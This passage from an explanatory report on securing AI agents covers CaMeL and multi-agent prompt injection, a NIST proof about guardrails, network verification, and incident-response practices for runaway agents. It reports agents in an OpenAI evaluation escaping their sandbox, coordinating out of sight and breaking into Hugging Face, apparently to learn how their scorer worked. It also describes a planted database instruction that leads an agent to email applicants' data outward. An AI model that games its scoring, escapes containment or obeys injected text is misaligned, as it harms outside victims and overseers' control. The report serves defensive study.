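GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that strong models no longer need CaMeL, because the result may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark. The tests with Gemini 4 Argon show how much an attacker can gain by adapting. CaMeL's main advantage for strong models is that it protects the plan whether or not the model recognises an attack, and a fixed list of attacks can't measure this.

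These experiments also ran without policies on tool calls, so the fall from 12.9% to 0.2% came from keeping untrusted text away from the planning model. The 21.6-point loss therefore doesn't include legitimate actions that a policy would have blocked.

Policies take work to write and maintain. If they are strict, the system keeps asking the user for approval, and a tired user may approve everything. Willison, who otherwise welcomes CaMeL, is uneasy about any design that requires ordinary users to think about security rules.

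CaMeL also takes longer to run. According to *ToolFence* (2026), the delay comes from writing and interpreting the plan, rewriting it after errors, and calling the quarantined model for each piece of untrusted text.

### When one agent instructs another

The few attacks that succeeded against individual CaMeL agents all crossed from one agent to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a request to summarise a database of job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, a messaging service. They had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

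A database agent fetched the records, and the central agent had them summarised. Neither agent's planning model saw the records, so neither plan changed. But the central agent pasted the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to a third agent that handled messages. The third agent treated everything in that request as coming from its user. Its planning model read the instruction and added a line that emailed the details to the outsider.

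This is the same careless mistake that allows SQL injection, with an agent in place of the database, and the solution is similar. In multi-CaMeL, the central agent sends a fixed instruction, such as a request to deliver the supplied content to the supplied recipient, and passes the content separately. The third agent's planning model receives only the instruction. This separation lowered the success rate on the industrial tasks by another 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

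The software that enforces this separation can also have faults. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge a criticism by Garby and colleagues that CaMeL's interpreter sometimes fails to track when one value depends on another. Suppose a plan sets a variable to "yes" if an email mentions a merger and otherwise leaves it at "no". A "no" also depends on what the email says, but the interpreter may still tag it as trusted. Multi-CaMeL has the same fault because it uses the same interpreter.

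### Before operation and on each request

Most of these protections have one part that developers fix in advance and another that acts while the system runs.

| Protection | Fixed before operation | On each request |
|---|---|---|
| Training against injections | The model's parameters | The model may ignore injected text |
| Input filter | The detection method and its threshold | Flags or removes suspicious text |
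| Restricted access | The data and tools available to the assistant | Ordinary software refuses everything else |
| CaMeL | The separation of the two models, the tagging rules and the policies | Writes a plan, tags values and checks each tool call |
| User approval | The actions that require approval | A person accepts or refuses |
| Output filter | The patterns or destinations to block | Checks the answer before delivery |

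Restricted access is the simplest of these to reason about. David C quotes a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing information from somebody should drop to that person's privileges. Under this rule, Copilot would have lost access to internal documents as soon as it read an outsider's email, and EchoLeak would have had nothing to disclose. But Copilot also couldn't have done the kind of work people buy it for, such as comparing a supplier's emailed offer with the company's existing contract.

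More selective designs face the same trade-off. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by 11 researchers from organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft. The paper's designs deliberately stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks. A company can accept that restriction more easily for an assistant that books meeting rooms than for one meant to help with anything.

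How much protection is possible also depends on how much the user specifies. Ma and colleagues divided requests into three groups: those that specify everything ("pay Anna 50 euros"), those that name the action but leave the details to a document ("pay the attached invoice"), and those that leave even the action open ("do what this email asks"). Attacks succeeded far more often against the third group. CaMeL could plan the invoice payment in advance and check the recipient against a policy, but it has little basis for a plan when the email is supposed to supply one.

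Ma and colleagues found that most of the ten defences either let attacks through or made the agent considerably less useful, but some system-level defences still protected agents against adaptive attacks. The evidence favours putting firm limits around the model first, then using training and filters to reduce how often an attack tests those limits. An operator can also log failed tool calls, since David C expects attackers to need several attempts before an injection works. Logging would help less against an attacker who perfects the message on their own copy of the same assistant and sends it only once.

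## A 2026 NIST proof and the limits of testing before use

Researchers keep finding prompts that get past the safeguards around language models. On 9 June 2026, NIST offered a mathematical reason when it announced a proof that no finite set of safeguards is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". According to NIST, there will always be some prompt that makes an AI system disregard its rules. Developers therefore have to keep looking for weaknesses and updating the system, rather than securing it once.

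The proof is by Apostol Vassilev, first author of NIST's attack taxonomy. The peer-reviewed journal IEEE Security & Privacy published it on 14 May 2026 as *Robust AI Security and Alignment*.

### The theorem

Vassilev's December 2025 preprint models a system that accepts any string of text as a prompt. The organisation that runs the system has a policy Π, and Γ is the set of prompts that Π forbids. Γ is infinite, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by putting a harmless sentence in front of it. An attack is a prompt that gets the system to violate the policy.

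Safeguards of every kind, from filters on training data to monitoring, count as a checker C. The checker receives a statement T and a proposed proof p, and returns 1 only if T is true and p is a proof of it that the checker can verify. The theorem is:

for every checker C there is a true statement T such that C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p

In plain words, every safeguard misses some truth about the forbidden prompts. Vassilev concludes that some hostile prompts will evade any policy.

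### The argument

Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent, finite set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Vassilev adapts a version that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, which concerns the length of computer programs. A short program can print the letter "a" a million times, but a million random letters usually need a program about as long as the letters themselves. For a forbidden prompt x and a number n, let

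T = "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits"

Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Γ is infinite, so T is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.

Suppose n is a million and the checker can verify T for at least one prompt. Someone could write a program that goes through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, shortest first, until the checker accepts a proof of T for one of the prompts, and then outputs that prompt. Most of this program is the same for every n. Writing down n takes 20 bits, so if the fixed part, which includes the checker, takes 10,000 bits, the whole program takes about 10,020.

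So a program of 10,020 bits outputs x, although the checker has just certified that every program that outputs x is longer than a million bits. This can't happen, because the checker accepts only true statements. The search must run forever, so the checker can't verify T for any prompt, even though T is true for infinitely many.

### What the checker fails to prove

There appears to be no published criticism of the proof, so the objections here are the present author's own, and nobody has reviewed them.

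For prompts of unlimited length, the mathematics is standard, but it doesn't support the conclusion about attacks. The checker can't prove how long a program has to be to output a certain prompt. A filter has to determine whether the policy forbids the prompt, which doesn't require knowing that length.

Suppose a policy forbids every prompt containing the letter q, and a filter blocks any prompt in which it finds one. The theorem holds here, because the policy forbids infinitely many prompts and the filter can't prove T for the complicated ones. Yet the filter still blocks every forbidden prompt. The policy is artificial, but it meets the paper's definitions and shows that a finite rule can cover infinitely many prompts.

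Real policies concern meaning, which is much harder to check than spelling. Vassilev describes how attackers exploit this by writing a request as a poem, framing it as role play, building up to it over a long conversation, or drawing a forbidden word with keyboard characters. Ambiguity of meaning is a good reason to expect evasions, and I think it is the main support for the conclusion. But it is an observation about language and today's filters, and the proof doesn't use it.

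The conclusion also assumes that a safeguard lets through whatever it can't prove harmful. A bank could instead have its assistant answer only 50 approved questions. The assistant would refuse many harmless requests, but an attacker couldn't get a harmful one through just because the safeguard can't prove it harmful.

A follow-up, Hasan's *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), has the same gap. It proves that for large n no fixed set of rules can establish both that a case complies with a policy and that the shortest program that outputs the case is longer than n. Hasan infers that no fixed verifier can certify all complex cases that comply. But if the policy is that a car must not exceed 50 km/h, a verifier can certify a case with a complicated camera picture by comparing the chosen speed with 50, without proving that the picture is complicated.

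A claim close to NIST's does hold for assistants that write programs. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) proves that no set of mechanically checkable rules can approve every program that never performs a forbidden action and reject every program that does. For example, a program could search the even numbers above 2 for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and perform the forbidden action if it finds one. Mathematicians don't know whether such a number exists, so no one can currently certify that this program is safe. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) similarly proves that no automatic guardrail can block every dangerous program without also blocking some safe ones.

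These results depend on programs that may run forever. With a time limit, Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper can settle every case, although it has to run some programs for almost the whole limit. His simulations of 2.2 million random programs suggest that hard cases rarely arise by chance, but an attacker would construct them.

### Prompts of limited length

Vassilev has a second theorem for real systems, which accept only a limited amount of text. This theorem has a further problem, because n can no longer grow without limit.

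Any prompt has a program that prints it and is only slightly longer than the prompt. Suppose a system accepts prompts of up to a million tokens, with about four characters per token, so that the longest prompt is at most about 32 million bits. If n is much above 32 million, T is false for every prompt the system can accept. But the contradiction requires n to be larger than the search program, which contains the checker. If the checker is a language model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each, it takes up 128 billion bits, about 4,000 times the length of the longest prompt. Any n large enough for the contradiction then makes T false for every prompt the system can accept.

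Vassilev considers the case in which T is false for every prompt. He counts this as satisfying the theorem, because the checker can't verify a false statement. But the theorem requires a true statement that the checker can't verify. The argument still works for a safeguard much smaller than the longest prompt, such as a keyword filter of a few kilobytes.

For a fixed model with limited inputs and outputs, a tester could in principle run every prompt and check the results. But there are again too many possible inputs, and Vassilev himself writes that there aren't enough resources on Earth to test them all. This limit is practical and doesn't depend on Gödel's incompleteness theorems.

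*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) makes that distinction more carefully. According to the paper, verification is undecidable in open domains, while in certain bounded environments it is "PSPACE-hard" in the worst case. This means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, but that does not by itself make verification impossible.

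### Existence and cost

Even if every safeguard had a prompt that defeated it, the system might still be secure in practice. Every encrypted file has a key that opens it, but people rely on encryption because nobody can find a 128-bit key by guessing. Security depends on how much work it takes to find the prompt, which the proof does not measure. NIST says the proof gives attackers no method for finding such a prompt.

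The evidence that attackers can find such prompts comes from experiments with adaptive attacks, such as those of Nasr and colleagues. Reporting on the proof has mixed it with experimental evidence. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) repeats NIST's reading and adds that attacks bypassed the safeguards of Claude Haiku in 72% of cases and those of GPT-4o in 57%. But those attacks changed θ by fine-tuning the models, so the results are weak evidence of what a prompt can do to an unchanged model.

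### Proving a property of one network

These results don't rule out proving a particular property of a particular network before it goes into use. Programs called neural-network verifiers do this. The user supplies the network, a range for each input, and a condition on the output. The verifier then proves that every input in the range meets the condition, finds an input that breaks it, or runs out of time.

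Most verifiers are at their best on networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Suppose a tiny network has one input x between −1 and 1 and computes

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The buyer wants proof that y never exceeds 1.5. The verifier first works out a range for each unit separately. Each can be anything from 0 to 1, so this proves only that y is at most 2. The estimate is too cautious because the two units can't reach 1 at the same time.

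The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases. If x is zero or more, the second unit outputs 0 and y = x, so y is at most 1. If x is below zero, the first unit outputs 0 and y = −x, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the property holds.

A test could have tried a million values of x and found no violation, but there could still have been one at a value in between. The proof covers every value of x, including any that an attacker might choose. This is the best argument for checking before use, and it also applies to a randomised-smoothing certificate, though only within the certified radius.

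### Why the problem is NP-complete

Each split doubles the number of cases. With 100 units that could be on or off, there may be 2¹⁰⁰ cases, or about 10³⁰. Good verifiers avoid checking most of them, but probably no method can always avoid enough to finish quickly. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, a result that *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites as a limit on verifying alignment. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. A fast method for one such problem would solve all the others quickly too.

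We can see why by turning a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle has several true-or-false variables and a list of conditions, such as "a is true, or b is true, or c is false". Give each variable an input x between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. For each condition, add up x for every variable that should be true and 1 − x for every variable that should be false, and call the sum s. The network computes

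y = Σ [1 − ReLU(1 − s)] + Σ [2·ReLU(x − ½) + 2·ReLU(½ − x)]

with one term in the first sum for each condition and one in the second for each variable. No term can exceed 1. A variable's term reaches 1 only if x is exactly 0 or 1, and a condition's term reaches 1 only if s is at least 1, so that at least one part of the condition is met. With 50 variables and 200 conditions, y can reach 250 only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether y stays below 250 could therefore solve any such puzzle quickly.

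This statement is about the worst case. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* acknowledges that such limits don't make every restricted system or property hard to verify.

### What verifiers had to handle in 2026

Neural network verification has a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 13 tools and 3,618 problems on 553 networks. A tool earned 10 points for a correct answer and nothing for running out of time, but lost 150 points for a wrong answer. The table shows some of the competition's problems, which the tools didn't necessarily solve.

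| Network's task | Parameters | Input values | Property to prove | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 | Ten conditions on the advice given over ranges of inputs | 186 |
| Estimating the remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | Includes a stable estimate when 2 to 16 inputs change by 5% to 40% | 62 |
| Recognising road signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | Same answer when pixel values change by at most 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 | 45 |
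| Classifying small pictures with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Same answer when each colour value changes by up to 1/255 | 200 |
| Classifying photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | Same answer when anything from one pixel to the whole picture changes | 18 |

The number of parameters isn't a good guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its problems let only one pixel change. The two image-classifying transformers, which have the same basic design as language models, are tiny. According to the organisers' description, their designers made them shallow and narrow because transformers are so hard to verify. A language model with 8 billion parameters is about 100,000 times as large.

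Language models are hard to verify partly because of their size, but also because a verifier needs the property as a formula, and nobody has a formula for "doesn't help anyone build a weapon". For pictures, the usual formula covers only small changes to a single picture. The collision-avoidance network is a much better candidate because it has only five inputs, and an engineer can state what it should do over whole ranges of them.

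A proof's reliability also depends on the tool that produced it. One entrant, SobolBox, samples inputs and may report that a property holds if it finds no violation, an approach its developer calls "high-confidence but unsound". A team at Stony Brook University used Anthropic's Claude Code to build the second-place tool, vibecheck, in two months. A buyer who relies on a verification tool for an aircraft would want to know who has checked that the tool works correctly.

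Rounding causes another problem because many verifiers model exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. Ladner and colleagues put a counterexample in a separate class if it broke the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, because a difference that small may come from rounding.

### What clean tests can support

Without a proof, the buyer has to rely on tests. Let p be the share of ordinary inputs on which the system fails. If the tester draws n inputs independently from the ones the system will meet in use, the probability of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

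(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Passing 3,000 tests without a failure is evidence that a system's failure rate is below about 0.1%. That is useful for a low-volume system, but a service with ten million requests a day could still fail on up to 10,000 of them. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. The tests also have to be independent, and 3,000 rewordings of the same question are closer to a single test.

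The bound fails against an attacker because an attacker doesn't draw inputs at random. The fraud ring's pattern appears in only one in ten million honest payments, so a random sample of 3,000 has a 0.03% chance of including it, and the poisoned detector would almost certainly pass.

We can say how far the bound stretches. If no input is more than k times as likely in use as it was in testing, the failure rate in use is at most

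k × 3/n

For seasonal changes in shopping, k might be 2, and 3,000 clean tests would still support a rate below 0.2%. The fraud ring uses its pattern every time, so k is ten million and the bound is 10,000, which is useless because a rate can't exceed 1.

Testers can use attacks as test inputs instead. But 3,000 failed attempts by one attack program put an upper bound only on that program's success rate. A different attack may still succeed, as the adaptive attacks on the PIGuard filter did.

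### Why controls are needed during operation

NIST recommends red teams that constantly look for new hostile prompts, frequent updates to block those prompts, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The stated goal is to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the proof. Vassilev counts monitoring as one of the safeguards the theorem covers, so if the theorem showed that every filter can be bypassed, it would show the same for every monitor and every updated filter. The proof also includes no measure of cost, so it can't show that updates make attacks more expensive.

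A better argument is that checking is easier during operation. Before use, the developer has to establish that the output stays within S(x) for every input x, while a control during operation has to check only one output at a time. Nobody can prove that an assistant will never try to transfer more than 10,000 euros, whatever prompt it receives. But a few lines of code between the assistant and the bank can refuse any transfer above that amount, and the developer can prove before use that this code works for every possible amount.

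Systems also need controls during operation because they can change after approval. A proof about the parameters θ no longer applies once a bit flips in memory or the supplier releases an update. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* reports that no general algorithm can certify in advance that a verified property will still hold after the system next modifies itself. The operator would have to verify each new version.

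This works best for rules about what a control can see in a single action, such as an amount or an address. Secrecy is harder to enforce, since Pérez-Acle shows that watching a program eventually catches every forbidden action but that there is no equivalent for leaks. His test for a leak is to run two copies of the program with different secrets and compare everything they publish. If one copy publishes something more and the other doesn't, the second may have stopped, which would be a leak, or may only be slow.

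Judging intent from context is even harder. According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found in 2026 that prompt injection classifiers did little better than chance at detecting attacks that manipulate the context. They argue that any fixed policy will either admit such attacks or block legitimate requests.

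## Monitoring and incident response while a system runs

A few lines of code can refuse every transfer above 10,000 euros, but operators also need to notice and stop behaviour that nobody anticipated when the rules were written. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for this in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. ("Super intelligence", or SI, means AI here.) According to National Law Review, the main audience is organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with limited human supervision, though companies that deploy agents can use them too.

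The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* notes that the guidance followed a summer in which several leading AI companies said their models had escaped from test environments. The model repository Hugging Face was one of the victims.

### The Hugging Face incident

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, although they should have had no internet access. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, and took steps to contain them.

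METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated separately. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board OpenAI hadn't approved, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

Accounts of the attack's purpose differ. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي* ("An American warning"), which summarises a BleepingComputer article sponsored by the security company BeyondTrust, describes the agents as looking for solutions to problems they had failed to solve. METR concluded that the attack was mainly a way to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. According to Lebanon24, OpenAI's researchers attributed the behaviour to training that had rewarded it.

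OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

### A threat with no outside attacker

An ordinary cybersecurity incident is an attack on a system or its information, while an SI control incident arises when an agent acts without instructions. The July attack was an ordinary incident for Hugging Face and a control incident for OpenAI. Control incidents don't have to involve hacking. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and unauthorised use of physical equipment.

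*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, sets a higher threshold than the agencies do, because it considers failures of human oversight with potentially catastrophic consequences. An agent that makes one unauthorised payment could meet the agencies' definition while falling far short of RAND's.

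These incidents need their own guidance because an agent starts with valid credentials and permission to run programs, so there may be no stolen password or malware for a security team to find. Removing the agent doesn't solve the problem either, because the operator will probably run the same model again with the same parameters, and it may do the same thing.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, written by an executive of the security company Mitiga, criticises the definition for leaving out agents that follow an injected prompt or a planted backdoor. BeyondTrust's expert adds that investigators usually can't tell at first why an agent acted. The complaint seems fair, though both companies sell security products. The operator should stop the agent in the first hour whatever the cause, so the omission matters more later, when the repair depends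 on whether somebody planted an instruction.

### Preparing for an incident

The practices build on NIST's general guide for security teams, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues. The first is to limit what an agent can reach. An agent that sorts disputed payments for a bank needs permission to read those payments but not to make transfers. The agencies recommend giving agents access only to approved network addresses, through a gateway that the operator monitors, and running them where possible on infrastructure that the operator discards after one use.

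They single out any channel through which an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model unmonitored. An operator can't shut down a copy on somebody else's computer.

Operators should also test these controls before relying on them, with both people and AI systems playing the attacker. The agencies add that operators should use AI systems this way only where actions outside the task "could not result in harm to critical systems". That caution makes sense because the dangerous system in July was itself being tested.

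The second practice covers the organisation, which needs a severity scale for incidents, regular drills, a way for outsiders to report problems, and independent auditors. Senior leaders should approve the risk before a training run, evaluation or deployment starts, although one assessment can cover several runs.

In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, warns that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks. It recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan before deployment, so that staff know what to do with the system while they investigate.

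### What a monitor can observe

The third practice is to define what each agent may do and watch for anything else. The agencies recommend monitoring the model, the host computer, the network and the harness, which is the software that connects the model to its tools. The table shows what different signals can reveal.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Known injections and repeated probing | New wording, or a trigger that looks harmless |
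| Outputs | Passwords, gibberish or plainly harmful content | A false answer that looks plausible |
| Tool calls | A payment to an unknown account, or a request for new permissions | Harmful use of a permitted action |
| Resource use | Very slow requests or large transfers of data | A small transfer spread over several weeks |
| Drift in behaviour | A change across thousands of decisions | A rare failure that hardly affects the average |

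Suppose the bank's fraud detector normally refuses 500 of 100,000 daily payments. Chance alone typically moves that total by about 22, so a day with only 420 refusals is a clear sign of a change. But a holiday could cause the same drop, and the total doesn't show which payments the detector should have refused. A fraud ring that gets ten payments a day past the detector would not noticeably change the total.

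Monitors can also read an agent's written reasoning, which may reveal a plan before the agent acts on it, but the agent produces that text itself. A TechRadar article recommends treating an agent's account of its actions as a claim and checking it against logs that other systems create. The article also objects that the four monitored layers leave out identity, meaning an agent's accounts and access tokens. If an agent logs in to a cloud storage service, the service's log will show which files the agent opened, even if the agent's report leaves them out.

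The fourth practice is to protect the monitors. Agents shouldn't be able to reach monitoring tools or logs, and operators should treat everything an agent writes as a possible attack on whatever reads it. If the monitor is itself a language model, the agent's output is untrusted text in the monitor's input, so the monitor is open to prompt injection. The agencies recommend several monitoring models, ideally from different families, according to Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?*

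They also recommend canaries, which are decoys that no legitimate task uses. An operator could leave a fake password outside the area where an agent is supposed to work. If anyone tries the password, something has probably got out of that area.

### Stopping the agent and keeping the evidence

An operator can respond to an alarm by blocking a single action, such as one payment, and letting the agent continue the rest of its task. If the agent keeps attempting forbidden actions, the operator can reduce its permissions, perhaps to read-only access. Reverting to an earlier model helps if an update introduced the problem, but the earlier version may have the same backdoor or lack a later security fix.

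Shutting an agent down is the most reliable way to stop its next action, but it can also harm people who depend on the service. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that operators who can't tell how far an incident has spread may suspend far more of a system than they need to.

For training and evaluation, the agencies recommend automatically stopping the affected run. Depending on the severity, operators should also pause similar agents and check whether they were involved. In the Hugging Face incident, stopping only the first agent caught would have left hundreds of others running. Operators also need a shutdown policy for when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it.

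Stopping an agent doesn't cancel a password it has already copied, so the operator has to revoke every credential the agent could have used, which can be difficult. The BeyondTrust article describes a leak at OpenCode, whose hosted service stored users' keys to other AI providers. Only the company that issued a key could cancel it, at the account holder's request, and the account holder might not know about the leak. Some users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in a night.

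Investigators also need evidence, so the agencies recommend preserving the model's weights, its intermediate versions from training, the environment it ran in, and logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. The logs should include actions the controls blocked, because these show what else the agent attempted. An operator that uses disposable infrastructure has to save all of this before discarding the machines.

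In August 2026, CISA published guidance on logging for federal agencies. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* (2026) explains that a log can be useless if it arrives late, has unreliable timestamps or survives only as a summary. The federal baseline is to keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. These periods are reasonable because organisations may learn of a breach months later. TechRadar reports that OpenAI notified Australia of a breach 84 days after it happened, by which time an organisation that kept its logs for only 60 days would have deleted the evidence.

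### Restarting and reporting

The seventh practice is to verify containment before agents resume work. Operators should rebuild the system from approved copies of the weights, code and settings, fix whatever weakness the agent exploited, and check that the monitors and shutdown mechanisms work. They can also replay the agent's recorded actions to see whether the new controls would have caught them.

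If a developer penalises a model during training each time a monitor detects it breaking a rule, the training could teach the model either to follow the rule or to break it in ways the monitor doesn't detect. The agencies therefore recommend "training-safe recovery", meaning a repair that neither reinforces the bad behaviour nor makes it harder to detect.

The last three practices concern telling other people. Developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including third parties that weren't the final target, and give those organisations' responders timelines and transcripts. The agencies also invite developers to share information about incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA, beyond any reports the law requires. Where appropriate, they recommend telling the public as early as feasible.

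A TechRadar writer argues that the guidance neglects the victims, who weren't training or evaluating agents and so aren't its intended readers. He counts about 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four AI companies disclosed between July and October, and says about half of the incidents reached an outside party. The notification practice partly addresses his concern, but it depends on the developer noticing the incident. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on it before OpenAI knew that its own agents were probably responsible.

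### What the May workshop found missing

On 14 May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face incident, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents for more than 400 participants. Participants found that ordinary security monitoring can miss important events, and NIST published the findings in November. According to ExecutiveGov, tools that monitor networks, computers and accounts may not capture prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour or unauthorised agent actions. In a case like EchoLeak, a network tool might record an email arriving and an approved service sending data, both of which are routine.

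Participants recommended recording more of what happens inside an agent between the request and the action. MeriTalk reports that they also identified a conflict between keeping this evidence and protecting sensitive information, since the records may contain customers' messages and confidential documents.

Containment was another gap. Security teams often isolate an infected computer by disconnecting it from the network, but this may not stop an agent that has access to email, cloud storage and a payment service. Its access tokens remain valid, and jobs it has already started on those services may continue. Participants wanted the operator to cut off each account and service the agent has permission to use, which requires an up-to-date list of them. Suppliers will hold some of the records and controls, so participants recommended contracts that require suppliers to report incidents and provide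 evidence.

Incidents involving AI can also be impossible to reproduce, because the same model may behave differently under similar conditions. If an agent takes a forbidden action in one run out of 1,000, investigators need about 3,000 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it again. This assumes they can recreate the original conditions, including web pages that may have changed since.

Investigators can avoid part of this problem by replaying the agent's recorded actions against the new controls to see which actions they stop. The model then doesn't need to make the same choices again. However, this tests the controls only against the recorded actions, and the agent may act differently next time.

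Participants also warned that automated attacks and agent failures may develop faster than people can respond. NIST plans to update its incident-response guide but hasn't set a deadline. Automatic responses could solve the problem of speed if the alarms that trigger them are reliable enough.

### A thousand false alarms for each attack

Suppose that one request in 100,000 is an attack. A monitor catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, which sounds excellent. For every 100,000 requests, it produces on average

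true alarms: 1 × 0.99 = 0.99

false alarms: 99,999 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

There are about 1,000 false alarms for each true one. In general, if b is the share of requests that are attacks, t the share of attacks that the monitor catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it flags, then

share of alarms that are real = t·b / (t·b + f·(1 − b))

In this example, only about 0.1% of alarms are real attacks. Catching every attack would barely change that share, because the false alarms come from the enormous number of harmless requests. Reducing the false alarm rate f from 1% to 0.01% would help far more, leaving about ten false alarms for each true one.

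Real incidents can be nearly as rare. The BeyondTrust article mentions a laboratory that disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500. The same monitor would raise about 1,410 false alarms in those evaluations, roughly 240 for each incident it caught.

Checking every step of an agent's work makes matters worse. In BeyondTrust's own research, coding agents issued about 1.28 million commands over four weeks in response to about 132,000 requests, or nearly ten per request. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of commands, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten harmless commands is

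1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

A second monitor can sharply reduce false alarms. If it checks only what the first one flagged, is just as accurate and makes independent errors, the 1,000 false alarms fall to ten, and the pair still catches 98% of attacks. A second copy of the same monitor would repeat the first one's mistakes, which is a good reason to follow the agencies' advice to use models from different families.

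Canaries raise few false alarms because harmless requests almost never touch them. A canary that caught only 20% of attacks but gave a false alarm once in ten million harmless requests would produce about 20 true alarms for each false one. An alarm from such a canary would justify stopping an agent immediately, even though the canary would miss most attacks.

### When to block and when to ask a person

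Let H be the harm from an attack that succeeds and K the cost of blocking a harmless request. With the original monitor, blocking everything it flags is worthwhile if

0.99 × H > 1,000 × K

If a wrongly blocked payment costs the bank 5 euros in staff time and annoyed customers, automatic blocking makes sense only when a typical attack would cost more than about 5,050 euros. Delaying a payment for a second check usually costs less than refusing it, so the bank could justify a delay for smaller attacks.

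This also helps explain why automatic shutdown suits training and evaluation, where no customer is waiting and wrongly stopping 1% of runs mostly wastes some computing time. But if every alarm paused all similar agents, an evaluation with 1,200 agents and a 1% false-alarm rate per agent would almost never finish, because about 12 agents would trigger false alarms. An operator needs stronger evidence before pausing them all, such as a triggered canary or a second monitor that agrees.

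Having people review every alarm isn't practical for a large service. With ten million requests a day, the monitor would flag about 100,000 harmless ones. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take more than 400 people working eight-hour days. Each reviewer would see a real attack about once every four days, and might well start clicking "harmless" out of habit.

Human review works better if the operator reserves it for actions that are hard to undo. If these make up 1% of requests, and the monitor flags them at the same rate, daily alarms fall to about 1,000, which four or five people could handle. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists human oversight that depends on the level of risk, and monitoring with the ability to reverse an agent's actions, among the measures that organisations asked for most often when they responded to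 NIST's earlier request for information about agents.

The software can hold a flagged transfer until a reviewer releases it, so the reviewer doesn't have to react faster than the agent. It can let the agent make a flagged edit to a document immediately, as long as it keeps the old version. It should stop or reverse the flagged action before it suspends the user's account. Otherwise, an attacker could plant suspicious text in a shared document and get everyone whose assistant reads it locked out.

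## What the EU AI Act requires before and after a system enters use

The US practices for monitoring and incident response are voluntary. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, makes similar measures compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, describe two ways a system can qualify as high-risk. It may be a product that EU product law already regulates, such as a medical device, or a safety component of such a product. Or it may pose a significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights in a listed area such as education or employment.

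Software that screens job applicants belongs to the second group. The bank's fraud detector probably doesn't, because the Act's entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The European Commission's guidelines on classification may clarify borderline cases once they are finished, but they were still a draft in July 2026, according to the law firm Paul Weiss.

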